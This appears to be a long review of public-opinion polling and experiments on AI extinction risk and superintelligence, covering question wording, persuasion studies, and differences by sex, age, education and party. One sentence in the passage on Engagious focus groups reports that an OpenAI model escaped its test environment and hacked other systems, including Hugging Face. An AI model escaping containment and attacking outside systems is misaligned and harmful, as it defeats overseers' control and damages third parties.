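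In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities (often climate change) mattered more, 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Only 9% said that people would always control AI. One person had written a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another said that Siri couldn't take dictation properly. Many objectors were therefore disputing the urgency or the comparison with nuclear war, and might still have supported some precautions.

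### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

None of these questions asked whether companies should try to build a machine more intelligent than people. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* came close, and is one of the few polls to use the word "singularity". It defined this as the point at which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn any intellectual task that people can, exceeds human intelligence. The definition leaves out self-improvement. About three in five adults were concerned about the possibility. Morning Consult interviewed 2,203 adults online between April 3 and 6, 2023 (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023).

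In an online poll from September 2 to 6, 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded that year. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. However, the article quotes the question as being about "delaying super intelligence", and a voter could support delaying it without wanting to prevent it. The article also treats superintelligence as the same thing as AGI.

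The sponsor had a clear interest in the result. In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a press release about the same poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute says its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has "valid concerns" about AI, and that the field needs an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion". YouGov's fieldwork was independent, but a client chooses the questions. The institute's polls tend to find more support for caution than other polls do. In its July poll, 72% wanted to slow AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents to a 2023 Sentience Institute survey thought AI development was too fast, and in a Public First poll that March, 33% wanted to slow it. In all three polls, far fewer people wanted to speed it up.

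Public First asked Americans directly about superintelligence in *What does the public think about AI?* (May 2024), describing it as "an AI significantly more intelligent than any human". Trying to create one was a good idea according to 23% of respondents, and the other 77% included people with no opinion. While 47% thought a superintelligence would probably seek power for itself and 40% that it would try to destroy human civilization, about 30% expected it to radically speed up economic growth.

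The report doesn't name a sponsor. In its foreword, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, complains that the media regularly vilify AI. So both a report with a foreword sympathetic to AI and a poll by a campaign for caution found that only a minority of Americans wanted superintelligence. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe had found slightly more support than opposition for developing high-level machine intelligence, but they asked about a less powerful machine, so the comparison doesn't prove that opinion had changed.

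In the same Public First report, 44% of respondents said they hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence. Many were therefore judging a plan they had just learned about, and such opinions can change easily. Respondents were also less cautious when caution could mean losing the lead to another country. Asked to choose, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, and 35% wanted it to develop AI responsibly even if a country such as China took the lead.

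### Whom the warnings served

Most Americans distrusted the AI companies whose leaders were now warning the public about the technology. In a June 2023 Ipsos poll, 83% did not trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly. In an article quoted by Mind Matters (2023), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel attributed this distrust to experience with social media, which had made people doubt that technical progress is good by default.

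Some critics thought the warnings were self-serving. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and strict licensing rules could keep out smaller competitors that can't afford the legal costs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models.

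The signatures give this charge some support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, which called for no specific action from them, but not the March letter, which called for a halt to their most important work. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company, which stood to gain if the leaders paused. But a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct, and commercial interest doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who left Google that May so that he could speak freely. It also doesn't explain why researchers expressed similar fears in the AI Impacts survey that autumn, where their individual answers were private.

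The other charge was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The pause letter's first citation is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

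This criticism was partly unfair. The letter raises propaganda and lost jobs before it mentions nonhuman minds, says that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and calls for watermarks on AI-made material and legal liability for harm. But it doesn't mention the low-paid workers who label data. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the May statement, saying that societies can deal with several risks at once and would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms. That October the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in a letter that called for laws against both.

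According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), the public's most prominent concerns about AI were misinformation, automation and loss of privacy, while losing control of AI ranked lower. Polls can't show whether talk of extinction made people care less about these present harms, but researchers later tested this by experiment. AI got little public attention in any case, since fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem in 2023.

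## How wording and argument change people's answers

In polls since 2025, the share of Americans who fear or expect that AI will end humanity has ranged from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. Opinion probably moved a little, but the pollsters also asked different questions, so a person whose beliefs never changed could have sounded alarmed in one poll and calm in the next. Experiments can separate the effect of a question or an argument from a real difference of opinion, and most of the effects they have found are small.

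### Four polls about human survival

In March 2025, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. That October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults to rate a list of predictions about AI, including that it would destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument and Quinnipiac University asked their own versions of the question in 2026.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
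|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity", at some point in the future | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

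Some of this spread is easy to understand. Ruth, the invented nurse who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance, would be concerned in the first and last polls but would choose "not very likely" in the second. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". Most people would agree that nuclear weapons threaten human survival, but few expect nuclear war to kill everyone. It makes sense that Quinnipiac got the highest figure.

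By the same reasoning, though, more people should have been concerned in March 2025 than called destruction likely in October, and the opposite happened. The choice of panel can't explain much of this, since YouGov ran both polls. The answer options may explain more, because the October question had no "not sure" option. When the previous question asked the same people whether AI would be mostly positive or mostly negative for humanity, 13% chose "not sure". If 13% had been able to choose it again, and had come equally from the likely and unlikely answers, the share calling destruction likely would have been about 46% instead of 53%. If all of them had come from "somewhat likely", it would have been 40%, close to the March figure.

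Other differences could have had the same effect. Before people reached the list, they had seen about twenty questions on AI, including several about addiction to chatbots or romance with them. Americans may also have become more pessimistic about AI. In June 2025, YouGov found them increasingly likely to say that it would affect society negatively.

The Argument's 27% is about half of Yahoo/YouGov's 53%, although both polls asked what was likely. The Argument surveyed registered voters instead of all adults, but that can't be the main reason for the gap. Even if three in ten adults were unregistered and all of them called extinction likely, the figure for all adults would be only 49%. "Destroy humanity" may have seemed broader than "extinct", since it could also mean ruining what makes life human.

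Answers also depend on whether people judge AI alone or alongside other dangers. When YouGov's August 2025 poll asked respondents to name up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% named nuclear war and 16% named robots or AI.

The timing of the Quinnipiac University Poll is another complication, because its interviews took place after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. The warnings may have raised fears about survival, but they don't seem to have turned people against AI in general. The poll found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March 2026.

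These explanations are guesses, because the polls differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to random halves of one sample on the same days. Yahoo/YouGov did this in the same October survey with a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. Half the respondents read a plain question, and the other half also read a quotation from President Trump promising that the building would be "more beautiful than ever". In both halves, 26% approved, so the quotation evidently made little difference. The survey did not split its sample this way for the AI predictions.

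### Changing the word "AI"

Zhang and Dafoe included several experiments of this kind in their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report, describes two. In the first, each respondent saw one of four terms, "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with no definition, and ticked which of ten technologies they thought used it. Most of those who saw "artificial intelligence" ticked social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%) and driverless cars (56%). Most didn't tick Google Search or Google Translate.

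The term people saw affected their answers for nine of the ten technologies. According to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, people who saw "automation" ticked about one more technology than people who saw "artificial intelligence", and people who saw "robotics" ticked about half a technology fewer.

The second experiment tested whether this also changes people's judgements. A random third of the sample were asked whether AI requires careful management, another third about robots, and the rest about both together. Overall, more than eight in ten agreed, and the groups differed by no more than chance would produce. This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because hardly anyone opposes careful management of anything. A better test for the singularity would compare "AI" with "superintelligence" in a question that divides people.

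Zhang and Dafoe asked the same people whether they supported developing AI and, later in the survey, whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence, on a five-point scale. The comparison was not randomised, since everyone answered both questions, and the questions in between may have influenced their second answer.

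When YouGov asked its question about the end of the human race with "a technology" in place of "AI", 41% were concerned, compared with 37% for AI. The difference is small, even though "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Many respondents may have been expressing general unease instead of weighing a particular danger.

Some changes in wording have no detectable effect on survey answers. Zhang and Dafoe asked four groups whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroy. The question specified 10 years for one group, 20 for another, 50 for a third and no period for the fourth. The groups gave similar answers.

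### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as biased decisions, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various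 outcomes were, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect of the extinction headlines | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | February, 3,000 Americans | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 4,800 Americans | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
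| Impact of present harms (1–10) | May, 3,000 Americans and Britons | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| | June | +0.07 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Reading about extinction made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. If the stories also distracted people from present harms, the last six rows should contain negative numbers, and only one does. That result, from May, is large enough to take seriously, but it did not recur in the bigger June experiment. The June figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale,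 so any such distraction is probably slight. Participants also still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

The experiments don't settle the whole complaint, because participants can raise one rating without lowering another, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but considers the effect on funding and regulators' attention an open question.

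### Arguments, counterarguments and a dummy

In 2024 AI Impacts ran four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, asking them to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Respondents then read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results as "very confusing".

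In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a great deal to producing music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. Some respondents must have been going along with the exercise instead of following the reasoning.

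The first of the four polls listed counterarguments under each argument. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The polls were separate and the first was small, so chance or a different mix of respondents could have contributed to the change. Still, a campaigner who tests a message by presenting only one side may learn little about how it would fare in a debate.

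How people entered their answers seemed to matter more than the arguments did. They gave substantially lower first estimates when they chose from buttons, including one for less than 1% and one for 1–5%, than when they used a slider or typed a number. Offering these buttons may have made low answers seem more reasonable. The least effective argument told people that experts put the chance of extinction at perhaps 5%. The median respondent had started at 11%, so the experts' figure may have reassured people.

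Noah Wilson got a more dramatic result in a pilot study, where 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. But people who have just read a worrying article can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Asking for an estimate before and after, as AI Impacts did, makes that answer less obvious.

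### An evening at Harvard

Views moved further at a public talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote up the survey themselves as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

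About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered both before and after it. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only four were undergraduates. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That looks like a jump of 20 points, but the ranges are wide and the median can move up a whole range when only a few people do. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers moved the most:

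| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already know the arguments may have less to learn from hearing them again. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk might well decide they had known very little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

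The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group, so nobody knows how much the 89 would have changed their answers without the talk. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker know which answers he wants, and anonymity only partly removes the pressure to give them. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. Answering a hard question a second time also leads some people to revise their answer, as AI Impacts found even with an argument about music. A fairer test would invite more people than the hall can hold, admit them by lottery, and survey everybody a week later.

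Even a fair test's results would apply only to the kind of people who go to such events. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same sentence in a 2024 survey.

### Jobs, children, China and the messenger

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

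Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The ranking fits these explanations but doesn't test them. It also doesn't show that any message changed anyone's mind, because people may prefer messages they already agree with. And a forced ranking always puts something last, even if every message is effective. Trippenbach and colleagues also use the paper to argue for campaigning on everyday harms.

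Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives partly similar advice, based on focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then recommends describing the recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before turning to catastrophe. Perhaps people take catastrophe more seriously after two examples they can picture, but focus groups can't show whether the order matters.

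Asking only about the benefits or only about the risks of superhuman AI would also be misleading, because a survey could then accurately report a majority for either side. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans about both, majorities thought the potential benefits were good reasons to develop it, and majorities thought the potential risks were good reasons not to.

Answers about competition with China also depend on how the question is worded. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a survey in which a representative sample of 2,000 Americans rated how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which voters had to choose, and most preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead.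 TIME reported an earlier poll in which large majorities were sceptical of racing China without regulation. These findings are compatible, since people can want their country to lead but want safety more. But the way the options are described also matters. When Public First asked Americans in 2024 whether to stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly even if China took the lead, more chose the frontier.

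*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) handles such trade-offs better, using a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, people in seven countries, including the United States and China, judged invented proposals for regulating AI. The researchers varied whether each proposal put innovation or safety first, whether public bodies or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each added to a proposal's appeal. People in every country generally preferred safety to innovation, whether the proposal concerned workplaces, policing or warfare. None of the proposals concerned superintelligence.

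It is harder to study how the speaker affects people's answers than how the argument does. Zhang and Dafoe tried to do so in an experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and three randomly assigned groups also read a short news article. One article quoted a national security official on staying ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third also mentioned that risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% on the report's measure.

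The articles made different arguments, so the experiment can't show whether Musk was more persuasive than Hawking or just had a more persuasive argument. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, showed voters quotations from public figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, without naming the speakers. This measures how voters react to the words alone. To measure the effect of the names, the institute would need to show a second random group the same quotations with the names attached.

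### How long a change lasts

Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts and the organisers of the Harvard event all measured people's views soon after the reading or the talk, and none asked again later. The best clues about how long such effects last come from research on other political subjects.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a steeper decline. The chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If Hoes and Gilardi's 0.25-point effect faded at similar rates, between 0.04 and 0.1 points would remain, too little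 for most polls to detect.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that a message is more persuasive in a survey than in daily life. A single conversation openly arguing against people's views on a universal basic income would have changed an estimated 21% of votes on it. Chatbots that slipped arguments into people's conversations over eight weeks would have changed about 1%, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The hidden arguments were presumably less thorough, but people in survey experiments also focus on one subject and answer questions about it immediately, which rarely happens in daily life.

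Yet opinion did change outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center found that concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and the rise had not faded three years later. During those eight months, people encountered the subject repeatedly and could try the technology themselves, so a single article or conversation is a poor model of what happened.

### Whether people had an opinion beforehand

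Responses to the predictions in the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll are good evidence that many people make up their answers on the spot. Of those polled, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since two futures that can't both happen may each seem "somewhat likely", and a machine might escape human control without being more intelligent than its makers.

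Another pair of answers is harder to defend. Only 47% said AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, but 53% then said AI was likely to destroy humanity. So at least about 6% said AI would probably destroy humanity but hadn't said its effect would be mostly negative. A few may have meant this, but most probably answered the second question without considering their first answer.

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people don't have settled opinions on most issues. They have a mix of often conflicting considerations, and answer based on whichever ones the question brings to mind. This would explain why a line of counterargument or a different set of buttons could shift estimates of extinction so easily. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, made much the same point when Jain presented the magazine's poll, saying that the formation of public opinion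 on AI "is literally happening in real time".

However, results don't jump about when a pollster repeats a question, as they should if people were answering entirely at random. The trade site MarketingProfs reported that 36% of people in YouGov's late 2024 survey were concerned about AI ending the human race, almost the same as the 37% in March 2025. The total can still stay steady while many individuals change their answers, as it did when young and middle-aged Americans moved in opposite directions in Pew's polls. To measure those changes, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same question months apart.

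Zhang and Dafoe's survey suggests how totals can stay steady while individual answers are unstable. GovAI reported a correlation of 0.61 between support for developing AI and support for developing high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who had never thought about machines that outperform humans may have started from their feelings about AI in general and adjusted a little. Those feelings seem fairly settled, but most people probably estimate the chance of extinction only when a pollster asks. Someone who distrusts AI companies can sincerely answer "very concerned" without having considered how a machine might kill everyone.

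## Who welcomes superintelligence and who fears it

Coelho and colleagues found that people who like today's AI also tend to like the idea of the singularity, which fits the idea that people judge superintelligence partly by their feelings about the AI they already know. Their typical participant, however, was mildly in favour of AI and mildly against the singularity. Views also vary with sex, age, education and political party, but less strongly, and the differences by age and party have changed direction within a few years.

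### Feelings about the singularity itself

Coelho and colleagues wrote a set of short scales for their 159 American participants. To measure attitudes to AI in general, they had people place AI between four pairs of opposites, such as "bad" and "good". For the other scales, people rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven statements measured fear of the singularity, such as fear for future generations. Four measured general feelings, such as whether the idea made people feel good. Eight described consequences, four good (such as more jobs) and four bad (such as more loneliness).

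Participants' average attitude to AI was slightly favourable, at 4.79 where 4 would be neutral. But their feelings about the singularity averaged 2.61, below the midpoint of 3, and fear averaged 3.38. They also agreed more that there would be bad consequences (3.67) than good ones (3.01).

| Correlation with | Attitude to AI | Feelings about the singularity | Fear of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
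| Feelings about the singularity | 0.57 | | −0.58 |
| Expecting good consequences | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Expecting bad consequences | −0.35 | −0.56 | 0.51 |
| Fear of the singularity | −0.30 | −0.58 | |
| Using AI more | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Being older | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.14 |

With so few people, chance could easily produce any correlation between about −0.16 and 0.16. The correlation between attitudes to AI and feelings about the singularity was 0.57, which is far outside that range and means the two share about a third of their variation. People who used AI more liked it somewhat more, but felt hardly any better about the singularity.

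Coelho and colleagues then fitted a model that estimates several of these links at once. They assumed that feelings and fear influence which consequences people expect, and that these expectations influence attitudes to AI. The total effect of feelings on attitudes was 0.79, of which 0.33 came through people's expectations of benefit and almost none through their expectations of harm. People who felt good about the singularity expected more good from it, and people who expected more good liked AI more. Expected harm had no detectable effect on attitudes once the model had allowed for everything else, possibly because people who like AI often expect some harm from it too.

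More fearful people liked AI less, with a correlation of −0.30, yet fear's total effect in the model was +0.32, which would mean that fear makes people like AI more. This result is probably a by-product of the overlap between fear and feelings. The model estimates the effect of fear among people whose feelings are otherwise the same, but few people are high or low on both. This makes the separate effects hard to estimate, and the sign of the weaker one can flip. The published correlations imply that fear and attitudes would be almost unrelated (about 0.05) among people with equal feelings.

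The model has other weaknesses. One of its measures of fit, RMSEA, was 0.092, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. More importantly, participants answered everything at one sitting, so the data can't show what causes what. Somebody may expect good things from the singularity because they enjoy using a chatbot, which would reverse the chain. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer causes, but suggest that the missing link from harms to attitudes may mean that public resistance to further AI development is fairly low. A sample of 159 people from a survey website is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

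### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) used a much better sample to study what people expect. Of a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, 1,026 answered online or on paper between June and October 2024. They said whether AI would lead to each of several developments, including superintelligent machines beyond human control.

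The researchers then looked for groups of people with similar answers, using a method called latent class analysis. A program searches for the groups that best explain which answers tend to occur together, and the researchers name them only afterwards. One standard criterion favoured three groups and another four. The researchers chose three, partly because three were easier to interpret.

| Thought AI would lead to | Everyone | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
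|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Much higher unemployment | 41% | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 39% | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 34% | 11% | 65% | Not reported |

In Sweden, most of the fear of AI is among the ambivalents, who make up about four-fifths of those expecting machines beyond human control. Most ambivalents also expected AI to transform medicine, so many of the people who fear AI also see good in it. The sceptics mostly doubt that AI will do much at all, good or bad. Judging from the overall figures, only around one in ten of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

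The yes-or-no format hides some of the worry. Ruth, the invented nurse who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance, would say that AI will not lead to uncontrollable superintelligence, and the program would probably count her as an optimist. The question also offers no answer for someone who expects a superintelligence that people can control. People may not hold these views firmly, because more of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines to do every job as well as humans (28%).

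Education was the strongest predictor of which group a person belonged to. The odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were 1.69 times as high for people with some education beyond secondary school. If half of the less educated people in those two groups were optimists, 63% of the more educated people would be. The difference is real, but too small to reliably predict a person's views from their education.

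### Men and women

Women are usually more negative about AI than men. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI's effect on society over the next twenty years to be negative, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected it to be positive. Pew asked about AI in general, but Coelho and colleagues found a similar difference in views of the singularity. If you picked one man and one woman at random from their sample, there would be about a 63% chance that the woman was more fearful than the man.

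A common explanation for women's more negative views of AI is that they have less experience of it. In 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the gap had nearly closed, at 50% and 47%, but women were still more negative. Men are still somewhat more likely to use chatbots daily, and more of them have heard a lot about AI, so experience may explain part of the difference in attitudes, but clearly not all of it.

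Some of the difference may also come from how readily people give an opinion. When Morning Consult asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were about "AI singularity", 62% of men and 54% of women were concerned, but 11% of men and 23% of women had no opinion. Among those who had one, 70% of both men and women were concerned.

Men do seem more willing than women to go ahead with superintelligence. In autumn 2025 Bryson Gillette polled Americans for the Future of Life Institute on how companies should develop superhuman AI. Only 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Two-thirds of that 16% were men, so roughly one man in five and one woman in ten accepted it. Men were also more likely than women to support high-level machine intelligence in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. Men and women may therefore worry about superintelligence to a similar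 degree but differ on whether to take the risk.

Sweden is an exception to the usual pattern. Fors Connolly and colleagues expected men to be more optimistic than women, but men's odds of being ambivalent instead of optimistic were about 1.5 times women's. Attitudes also differ between countries in other ways, so a gap between the sexes in America may not hold elsewhere.

### How the young turned against AI

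In 2021 young Americans were the age group least worried about AI in daily life. They no longer are. McClain and Park give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
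| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Among people over 30, nearly all the increase in concern came by 2023. Among those under 30, concern rose by another 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Some of this change may reflect a new generation with different views rather than individuals changing their minds, since everyone aged 25 to 29 in 2021 had left the group by 2026 and teenagers had joined it.

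Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Ignorance of the technology can't explain the younger group's greater pessimism, because 66% of them use chatbots, against 23% of the older group. One in five adults under 30 has turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Part of the gap in pessimism arises because 21% of the older group weren't sure. Excluding unsure respondents from both groups, the figures would be about 52% and 44%.

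Fear for jobs is still the most likely explanation. The youngest adults were also the most pessimistic about jobs in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, which makes sense because they have most of their working lives ahead of them. But young people are also divided on whether AI helps them in other ways. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 25% of adults under 30 said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said they hurt it, while older people were clearly more positive.

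None of this shows that young people have turned against superintelligence in particular. YouGov had already found them the most afraid of extinction in 2023, when they were still the least concerned about AI in daily life. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 39% of the people who accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions were aged 18 to 34, more than that group's share of the population. Younger Americans were also still more likely than older ones to trust AI in February 2026 (YouGov, 2026), though a young person may trust a chatbot's answer and still dread what the company behind it will do to the job market.

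### Education and everyday use

More educated Americans don't show the general optimism that Fors Connolly and colleagues found among more educated Swedes. For *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) asked a probability-based panel of Americans about AI's effects by 2040. According to their institute, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, graduates were more pessimistic than people with a high school education or less about AI's effects on privacy, elections, inequality and civility. But 46% of graduates expected AI to do more good than harm to people's daily work, compared with 21% of the less educated group.

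More educated people seem to worry more about the singularity itself. In Morning Consult's poll, 36% of people with a postgraduate degree were very concerned, compared with 26% of people without a degree. People without a degree were also far more likely to have no opinion (21% against 8%). Excluding those with no opinion narrows the gap to about 7 points, barely more than chance would explain.

Frequent users show the same mixture, as heavy use of AI seems to be common among both enthusiasts and worriers. People who used AI every week were more likely than non-users to be very concerned about the singularity (39% against 26%), and some of that difference remains after leaving out people with no opinion. Weekly users were unusual at the time, though, because ChatGPT was only four months old and two-thirds of adults hadn't used any AI application in the past month. In Bryson Gillette's more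 recent poll, 42% of those who accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions used AI tools daily.

Using AI has not removed people's worry about AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from July 2026, found that 48% of daily users and half of all adults were worried about AI. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

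### American parties swap places

Rutgers also found that American partisans had traded positions. The question was whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest:

| | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |
| All adults | 46% | 46% |

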